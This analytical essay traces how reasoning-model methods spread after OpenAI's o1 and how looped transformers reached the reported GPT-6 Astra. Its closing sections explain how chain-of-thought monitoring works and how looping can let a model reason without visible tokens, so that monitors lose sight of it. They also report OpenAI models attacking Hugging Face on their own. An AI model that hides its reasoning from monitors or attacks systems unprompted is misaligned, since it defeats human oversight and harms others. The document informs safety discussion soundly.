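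An early start does not rule out copying. A developer may work on a problem for a year, get stuck, and finish only after hearing how a rival solved it. Its engineers may later forget that they heard it, so even a sincere denial could be wrong. Merton quotes Freud's observation that apparently original ideas can have "hidden and long-forgotten sources". Dated records of the decisive experiments would be more convincing, but AI companies rarely have a reason to publish them.

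## The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Within six months, six other developers had released reasoning models. Their release dates are public, and DeepSeek and Moonshot described their training in detail, so there is more evidence than usual about how rivals came to share a method.

| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
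|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Access, with visible reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Access, with visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Weights and a paper |
| 22 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (date of paper) | Moonshot | 132 | A paper |
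| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | Access |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | Access, with visible reasoning |

DeepSeek (2024) announced that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems, and that its scores rose steadily as it reasoned for longer. This surprised people who followed the field. One of them, who wrote the post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* the same day, had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

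### What was public before o1

The main ideas had been public for some time. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They had a model write out its reasoning on a set of questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. This let a model improve from its own successful attempts, with people supplying only the answers.

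OpenAI published a paper on a different approach, process supervision, in May 2023. People marked about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the marks. It then used the second model to choose the best of many attempted solutions. OpenAI released the marked steps along with the paper, and many outsiders later guessed that o1 depended on something similar.

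In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath, a small model for mathematics. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was modest and the model was much weaker than o1, but DeepSeek evidently had a team working on reinforcement learning for mathematics well before OpenAI's launch.

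The press had also revealed OpenAI's work on reasoning. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and a source compared the method to STaR. The general aim was hardly secret. According to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview on the investor Sequoia Capital's podcast, many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

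If Q* did become o1, OpenAI had promising results about a year before DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, so the 69 days between the two releases are a poor measure of how long OpenAI had the method to itself.

### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that accompanied o1-preview, described the model's training in the same general terms as the system card, as large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It added that the model's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI illustrated this with two charts whose horizontal axes showed computing power on a logarithmic scale but gave no amounts.

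The post also reported that the model had learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one failed. The post included complete chains of thought for several problems, so rivals could see examples of successful reasoning.

OpenAI supported this with scores on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a "learned scoring function" raised this to 93%.

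OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it scored attempts during training, the model's size or the amount of compute. Customers saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the original, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor a model's unaltered thoughts for signs of manipulation.

The post left much room for wrong guesses. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a newsletter article that tried to reconstruct the method, called OpenAI's paragraphs "somewhat generic". Other outsiders suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible next steps, as AlphaGo does with moves, or that it needed a second model to mark each step. OpenAI's mention of a learned scoring function encouraged these guesses, although OpenAI described it only as a way to choose among finished attempts.

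### Learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek and Moonshot both got good results from a simpler method. They gave a model problems with known answers, let it attempt each problem several times, and rewarded the attempts that reached the correct answer. A program can check each attempt by comparing a number with the right answer or running code on a set of tests, so nobody has to write out the reasoning or mark its steps.

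The training algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes to the weights. GRPO does so by comparing attempts at the same problem. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_G, attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the six wrong ones scores about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It also limits how far a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

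If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The starting model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer, while one that succeeds 20% of the time has a 97% chance. This may partly explain why so many developers succeeded at about the same time. By 2024 several of them had pretrained models that could solve a fair number of hard problems by luck, which had not been true when the STaR paper came out.

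GRPO's main attraction was that it needed less memory and computation than PPO, the usual method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. But a rival that had never heard of GRPO could probably have managed with PPO. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. With large compute budgets, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute.

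### DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without training it on any worked examples beforehand. DeepSeek instructed the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

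Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 in total. After 10,400 updates, the model had learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about five of the 30 problems to 23. Taking the most common of several answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, reported 71.0% instead of 77.9%.

The model's reasoning also grew much longer, although nothing in the reward directly favoured length. The model began to check its work and go back over mistakes, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. OpenAI had described much the same habits in o1. The run took about eight days on 512 GPUs, which at $2 per GPU-hour would cost roughly $200,000 on top of the cost of V3-Base. A team with a working pipeline could therefore run the experiment several times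 in the 69 days between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview, though building the pipeline from nothing in that time would have been much harder.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
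3. It collected good answers from the resulting model, added material on writing and other general tasks, and trained on the mixture.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless.

After the first stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for V3-Base and 77.9% for R1-Zero. The later stages raised its score to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's. On AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7. R1-Zero's simple method, which a rival could describe in a paragraph, was therefore enough to reach nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and R1's longer training process mainly made the model usable as a product.

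DeepSeek also published its failures, which warned other teams what to avoid. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems because, in a long training run, the model learned to exploit the network's mistakes. In the paper's first version, they also reported that tree search and models that mark individual steps had not worked well for them. Two of the most popular theories about o1 were that it used these two methods.

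### How Kimi k1.5 compares

Moonshot's paper, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), appeared on a public archive on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded a model for reaching correct answers and compared each attempt with the average for its group. Neither company used tree search, a model to mark individual steps, or PPO's second network. Moonshot's model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%.

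Moonshot subtracted the group's average but, unlike GRPO, didn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example with two right answers in eight, a right answer scores 0.75 instead of 1.73. The standard deviation is smaller for problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, so GRPO gives those problems relatively more weight than Moonshot's rule does. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 under Moonshot's rule. If four are right, each scores 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Moonshot's rule.

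Moonshot also discouraged needlessly long reasoning. Among the attempts at one problem, it calculated

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

and added λ to the reward for a correct attempt. If the attempts ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct attempt of 2,000 tokens gained 0.5, one of 6,000 gained nothing, and one of 10,000 lost 0.5. Wrong attempts could lose reward for being long but never gained any for being short. DeepSeek had no such rule for R1-Zero and simply let the reasoning grow.

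Other differences came from the two companies' models and products. Kimi k1.5 handled images as well as text, and Moonshot trained it with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Its training always began with worked examples, so Moonshot had no equivalent of R1-Zero. DeepSeek released R1's weights, while Moonshot kept Kimi k1.5's private.

The papers appeared too close together for either team to have learned the method from the other's. Both teams left out tree search and step-by-step marking, though many outsiders had expected one or the other to be essential. This agreement is weak evidence that a secret passed between them, because both teams could have started with the simplest method and found that it worked, and Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 work for the idea of applying reinforcement learning to chains of thought. The differences in scoring, length and warm-up suggest that each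 team did its own engineering.

### Where each follower could have learned the method

Coincidence alone is unlikely to explain why six developers followed OpenAI so quickly. In the waiting-time model, if seven developers each needed a year on average, the chance that the other six would all follow the first within 165 days is about one in 430. The rivals must have learned something from OpenAI's launch, or started work earlier for the same reasons, or both. The balance differs between companies.

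DeepSeek has the best claim to an early start. It invented GRPO, and Junxiao Song, the researcher who proposed the method, also introduced automatic marking for mathematics problems. Hiring from OpenAI seems to have mattered little, since many of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. o1 probably gave the company confidence. Before September 2024, DeepSeek had gained about five percentage points from reinforcement learning on a small model. OpenAI then showed that a much larger effort could raise a model's score on AIME from 12% to 74%, and that the gains were to be found in long chains of thought.

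OpenAI suspected distillation as well, and DeepSeek responded in the expanded version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the last stage of pretraining. They concede that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

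Distillation is a poor explanation for R1-Zero, although outsiders can't check the training data and a web crawl can unintentionally include many of a rival's answers. OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply buy them. Most OpenAI answers on the web in 2024 came from older models, and GPT-4o solved only about 12% of the AIME problems, fewer than V3-Base solved before any reinforcement learning. The old answers may have made V3-Base a better starting point, but it could not have learned from them how to solve the 78% that R1-Zero solved.

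Alibaba learned at least part of the method from DeepSeek's publications. Its report on Qwen2.5-Math, dated 18 September 2024, describes training with GRPO and a program that checks answers. The report came out six days after o1-preview, so the work must have begun before o1-preview's release. Alibaba released QwQ in November but explained little about how it trained the model, so it is unclear how much o1 changed Alibaba's plans or whether Alibaba used answers from another company's model.

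Google may have needed the least help. In July 2024 DeepMind had announced AlphaProof, which learned through reinforcement learning to write computer-checkable proofs. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google also had the researchers, chips and language models of its own. It is reasonable to guess that o1 made Google release a reasoning model sooner, but Google has published nothing that would settle this.

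Moonshot's citation of OpenAI suggests that it learned something from the o1-preview launch, but doesn't show how much. It could have taken the rest from published work on reinforcement learning. A capable team could also have built much of the system in the 132 days between the launch and Moonshot's paper.

Less evidence is available for xAI than for the other developers because it published no comparable paper on Grok 3. Grok 3 came out only four weeks after the R1 paper, which was enough time to borrow a detail but hardly enough to build and train a large reasoning model from scratch. xAI could also have drawn on its staff's experience at other laboratories and on all the sources the earlier followers had used.

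Anthropic had the clearest opportunity to learn through hiring. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who both co-wrote OpenAI's process-supervision paper, joined Anthropic in May and August 2024. Schulman had also led the work that produced PPO. They knew a great deal about training models to reason, and may have known about o1. There is no public evidence that either passed on a secret, and Anthropic was the last of the six to release a reasoning model. Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

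### Did OpenAI give away too much?

With hindsight, one can argue that OpenAI should have explained less. It could have sold its impressive model without telling rivals that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought was responsible, or that the gains continued as it added compute. Rivals' managers had to decide whether to spend heavily on an uncertain method, and the two charts were the evidence they needed. The sample chains of thought also helped, because engineers could compare them with what their own models wrote. Members of the o1 team later discussed backtracking and the benefits of longer thinking in an interview with Sequoia Capital.

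But silence probably wouldn't have delayed OpenAI's competitors much. Customers would have noticed that o1 paused before answering and that they were billed for tokens they couldn't see. Anyone who had read the Strawberry story would have had a good idea of what those tokens were. DeepSeek and Alibaba were already training models on mathematics with GRPO, so OpenAI could at most have hidden from them how well the method worked at a larger scale, and o1's scores revealed that. OpenAI could have hidden the scores only by not releasing the model.

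OpenAI withheld the details that would have saved rivals the most work, such as how it chose problems, kept training stable and scored attempts. DeepSeek disclosed much more of this when it published R1 in January 2025. If OpenAI had disclosed even less, and this had delayed the first followers by two months (a guess), R1 would also have been published later, which might have mattered more to developers with less experience of reinforcement learning. Judging by the dates, I think the delay would have been weeks or a few months for DeepSeek, and less for Google.

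### When each company's progress sped up

Releasing a reasoning model is easier than getting the most out of the method. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million could bring large gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for a while, but he expected this to change as spending grew.

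Benchmark trends show roughly when the large gains came. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since o1-preview, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up by 90% and dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That date is probably imprecise because a small number of models determine the best score at any time. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

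In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and argued, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024 but steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. If the whole field had sped up twice, progress should now be four times as fast as it was originally.

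nostalgebraist therefore asked whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than it had at OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first model he found reliable for most of his daily coding, to 24 November. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic took about five months to follow o1-preview with a reasoning model of its own, and roughly another nine to get the full benefit of the method.

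The rival explanation is that Anthropic's AI models have begun to speed up its research. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report.

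If coding agents caused the acceleration, OpenAI should have benefited too, since Willison found its agent reliably useful from November 2025 as well. Data on how well OpenAI's models predict text show signs of a jump in 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the jump to OpenAI fixing its pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once. That would be a second improvement at OpenAI, which complicates the idea that each company accelerated once, but it wouldn't require AI to have done the research.

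A larger model could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit a jump with the Mythos model followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The explanations are compatible, because Anthropic could have improved its reinforcement learning, trained a larger model and used both to speed up its research.

Anthropic's records of how much reinforcement learning it did, and when, would help separate these causes. METR saw such records, so its judgement carries some weight against an argument from public scores. But METR also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

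## Looped transformers in 2025 and 2026

Looped transformers had a much slower start than reasoning models, which spread among the leading developers within six months of o1. Google researchers published the basic idea in 2018, and the first report of its use in a leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came eight years later.

### How looping works

An ordinary transformer passes each token's internal state, a long list of numbers, once through a stack of layers, each of which has its own weights and changes the state a little. A looped transformer passes the state through some of the same layers several times before it predicts the next token, so it does more calculation without more weights. Researchers also call this recurrent depth.

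Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, and colleagues published a clear version in February 2025. Their model has opening layers P, which process the text x, a middle block R, which repeats, and closing layers C, which produce the prediction. If s is the internal state and r is the number of passes, the model computes

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

prediction = C(sᵣ)

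The first state, s₀, is random. Every pass uses the same weights and receives e, so information about the text remains available throughout. Geiping's model has two opening layers, four layers in the repeating block and two closing layers. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layer applications, although the model has only eight different layers.

Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, has a simpler design that repeats the whole stack of layers, with no separate opening or closing layers. Ouro-1.4B applies its 24 layers four times, for 96 layer applications per token.

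Extra passes can help when one step depends on another. To answer where the sister of a company's founder was born, for example, a model has to recall the founder, then the sister, then the birthplace. If the layer that stores the birthplace comes before the one that identifies the sister, an ordinary model identifies her too late to look up the birthplace, but a looped model can look it up on the next pass.

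Easy tokens don't need every pass. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe how Ouro decides when to stop. After pass t, the model estimates a probability λₜ of stopping there if it hasn't stopped already. The chance that it would have stopped by pass n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops at the first pass where this reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. If the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance is 20% after one pass, 60% after two and 84% after three. With a threshold of 50%, the model stops after two passes, and with 80% it stops after three. Training this mechanism took some care, because the later passes tend to get more and more of the training until the model always uses the maximum. Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewarded the model for keeping its stopping probabilities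 spread out. They then trained the mechanism separately to stop when another pass would no longer improve the prediction much.

### The public record before Ouro

*Universal Transformers* (2018) already described most of this. It applied the same layer repeatedly and let each token stop after a different number of repetitions. It scored slightly better than the original transformer on a standard test of English-to-German translation. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the paper, later moved from Google to OpenAI, but the paper was public, so OpenAI's engineers could have learned the idea without him.

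According to 董 in *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in September 2026 that his 2015 paper *On Learning to Think* already contained the essence of the idea. That paper was about one network learning to query another, so the resemblance is fairly loose.

In 2019, Google researchers reused one set of weights in every layer of their ALBERT model for a different purpose, to save memory. Zhu and colleagues write that interest in reusing weights fell as models grew larger, then returned when developers wanted to fit capable models into less memory.

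*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 Google paper, gave a stronger reason to loop. On many reasoning tasks, a model that ran its k layers L times did nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

Geiping and colleagues tested the idea on a larger language model, with 3.5 billion weights and 800 billion training tokens. They varied the number of passes during training, with an average of 32, so that the model could use more or fewer afterwards. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more passes. 凤凰网 reports that it performed as well as a model with 50 billion weights, but that misreads a measure of computation. The repeating block has about 1.5 billion weights, so 32 passes through it take as much calculation as one pass through 48 billion, and the other layers bring the total to roughly 50 billion. Geiping and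 colleagues found only that the model kept improving up to about that much computation.

| Date | Model | Weights | Layers that repeat | Passes | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Geiping and colleagues' model | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 passes |
| October 2025 | Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| October 2025 | Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
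| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |

### What Ouro achieved

Ouro was the first public test of looping on close to a commercial amount of data. Zhu and colleagues trained both sizes on 7.7 trillion tokens from public datasets, nearly ten times as many tokens as Geiping's team had used. They compared Ouro-1.4B with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has nearly three times as many weights. Ouro scored 78.9% to Qwen's 72.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82.4% to 59.6% on the harder MATH500. Qwen scored higher on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, with 73.2% to Ouro's 67.4%.

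This pattern fits another of their results. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but looped models were much better at combining facts. At two bits per weight, Ouro-1.4B can hold about 2.8 billion bits and Qwen3-4B about 8 billion, so it isn't surprising that Ouro did worse on a knowledge test.

The comparison with Qwen doesn't isolate the effect of looping, though. Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics, code and worked answers, which probably explains some of its lead in mathematics. Ouro also does more computation per token than a standard model of its size. Four passes through its 1.4 billion weights, leaving out the parts that don't repeat, take about as much computation as one pass through 5 billion. Ouro therefore needs less memory for its weights than Qwen3-4B, but slightly more computation for each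 token it writes.

Ouro-1.4B took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, against about 9 × 10²³ for Qwen3-4B, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, counted again for every pass. Qwen's developers had used 36 trillion tokens, far more than a model of that size needs, because extra training improves a small model without increasing the compute required to run it.

The larger Ouro model was less convincing at reasoning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 8.3 million examples to produce reasoning versions, and report that the 2.6-billion-weight version matched or beat models with 8 billion weights on several tests. But it scored lower than Qwen3-8B on the AIME competition, solving 64.7% of the 2024 problems and 50.3% of the 2025 problems in single attempts, while Qwen3-8B solved 73.0% and 66.7%.

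### Where looping gives trouble

Zhu and colleagues also reported that errors sometimes jumped when they trained with eight passes. They suspected that repeating the layers amplified small disturbances, and after 3 trillion tokens they cut the number of passes to four. They also found that looped models needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step.

Reinforcement learning didn't help either. The standard software for generating many attempts quickly is built for models in which every token takes the same path, while Ouro can stop after any pass. Zhu and colleagues generated attempts with four passes and then trained as if the model had stopped earlier, but this brought no improvement. When they used four passes throughout, training ran normally, but the resulting model still didn't beat the fine-tuned one. They thought such small models might have had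 little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

Looping also saves less memory than one might expect. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, works through the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model of July 2026 that applies 22 layers twice. An ordinary model with 44 layers would need about the same computation and twice as many weights in its layers, but the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back, which make up a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion weights, would stay the same size. The ordinary model would have about 5.25 billion weights, so looping saves about 43% of the memory for weights.

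Looping doesn't reduce the memory a model needs to store the keys and values of earlier tokens, because each pass produces different ones. Nanbeige's developers tried making the two passes share this memory, but the model did worse. They also tried a third pass, which improved the results too little to justify the extra computation.

By 2026 many groups were working on these problems in public. Hayden Prairie and colleagues' *Parcae* and *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, both from April 2026, develop scaling laws, formulas that predict from small experiments how well a larger model will do. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies making training cheaper by tracing errors back through only some of the passes. Geiping's team had traced them through only the last eight. *Looped Transformers* (2026) cites proposals for steadier training and for compressing the stored keys and values across passes.

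Meta tested looping on a still larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) worked out how to combine looping with mixture-of-experts layers and tested the result on more than a trillion tokens. On reasoning tests, a looped model matched an ordinary model that had about twice as many weights and used the same training compute. Looping therefore roughly halved the memory needed for weights, but it brought little or no gain in compute efficiency (about 1x). The memory saving would still be valuable to a company that struggles to fit its models into chip memory. The paper is dated 30 September 2026, four weeks after Astra came out, but a study of this size must have started before Astra's release.

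### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. According to 董's account of the story, OpenAI was restricting the number of passes so that Astra's chain of thought would remain visible. An anonymous source who knew about Astra's development said that OpenAI had used the technique only to a "limited" degree, Gizmodo reported.

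OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly the next day. According to the translation in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, had a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

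Computational depth here means the number of steps a model must carry out in sequence to produce a token. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If it were 100 layers, Astra could have up to 200 layer applications, such as 100 layers run twice or 25 layers run eight times. Pachocki's statement therefore implies an upper limit on how much sequential computation Astra can do per token, but it doesn't reveal how many times the model loops.

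OpenAI published very little else about the design. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's data and training in a few general paragraphs and doesn't describe the architecture. Kahn wrote that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. The loop itself doesn't reduce it, because it takes as much computation as the same number of ordinary layers, but a looped model might need less overall if it wrote fewer tokens or replaced a larger model.

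### Who else has used it

Nanbeige4.2-3B was the clearest case before Astra of a developer building looping into a general language model. ByteDance helped to train Ouro and released the weights, but Ouro was a research project and doesn't show that ByteDance uses looping in its commercial models. Meta's scaling study likewise doesn't show that Meta uses looping in its commercial models. Google's researchers have worked on the idea the longest, from the 2018 paper to a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions, which gives some tokens more passes than others. None of those papers shows that Gemini is a looped model.

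Researchers have also added loops to models that other people had already trained, as Sean McLeish and colleagues did in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025). Such conversions show that the method is easy to try, but not that the models' original developers used it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing similar techniques by September 2026, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*. A headline from the same week in The Information's newsletter, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, also suggests wide interest. These discussions don't show that either company has trained a large model with such a technique, and OpenMythos, an outside guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is looped, is not evidence either way.

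Based on public evidence, OpenAI is the only leading American company to have put looping into a major product. If another has done so without announcing it, outsiders might not be able to tell.

### Why imitation worried people more than Astra

Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Investigators later reconstructed the incident, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways they could do so.

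This works partly because an ordinary transformer can't do much reasoning in sequence without writing something down. A later token can use what the model calculated for an earlier one, but only in layers above the one where it was calculated, so the longest chain of dependent steps is about as long as the stack of layers. To go further, the model has to write a token and start again at the bottom layer, and a monitor can read that token. The text isn't always an accurate account of the model's reasoning, but a long calculation generally has to leave some trace in it.

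Looping raises this limit. A model with 100 layers and ten passes could take 1,000 steps before writing anything. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's depth is far below that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that if OpenAI developed the technique further, it would "have the option to massively increase the recurrence" (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts*, 2026, a repost of a TechCrunch story).

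Several experts told Kahn they mainly feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and go further. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had encouraged developers to keep chains of thought readable, but no law required it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew.

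The fear of imitation is reasonable, because a company that keeps its model easy to monitor is the one that loses out if rivals' models become more capable. A rival that adopts looping keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk from models that nobody can monitor. Each company might prefer that nobody looped heavily and still do it if it expects the others to. Secrecy makes this worse, since a company that can't see its rivals' architectures can't check whether they are limiting their use of looping.

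But the published experiments suggest that a developer can't simply increase the number of passes. Eight passes made Ouro unstable, and Nanbeige's developers didn't think a third pass was worth the extra computation. Geiping's model worked with many more, but it was small and much weaker than current products. These limits may not last. *Truncate or Not?* cites a publicly available 2026 paper, *Looping Beyond Twice*, which offers a recipe for looped mixture-of-experts models.

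Zhu and colleagues think looping could make reasoning easier to check. Ouro can produce a prediction after every pass, so an observer can watch its answer change. Zhu and colleagues found that these intermediate predictions matched the final answer better than an ordinary written chain of thought does. That could help researchers study how a model reaches a short answer. It would be much less useful for investigating an attack, because a series of guesses at the next word doesn't show what the model is planning.

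### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists the decline among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026). Pachocki wrote that monitoring could become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and that strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence rather than to their architecture.

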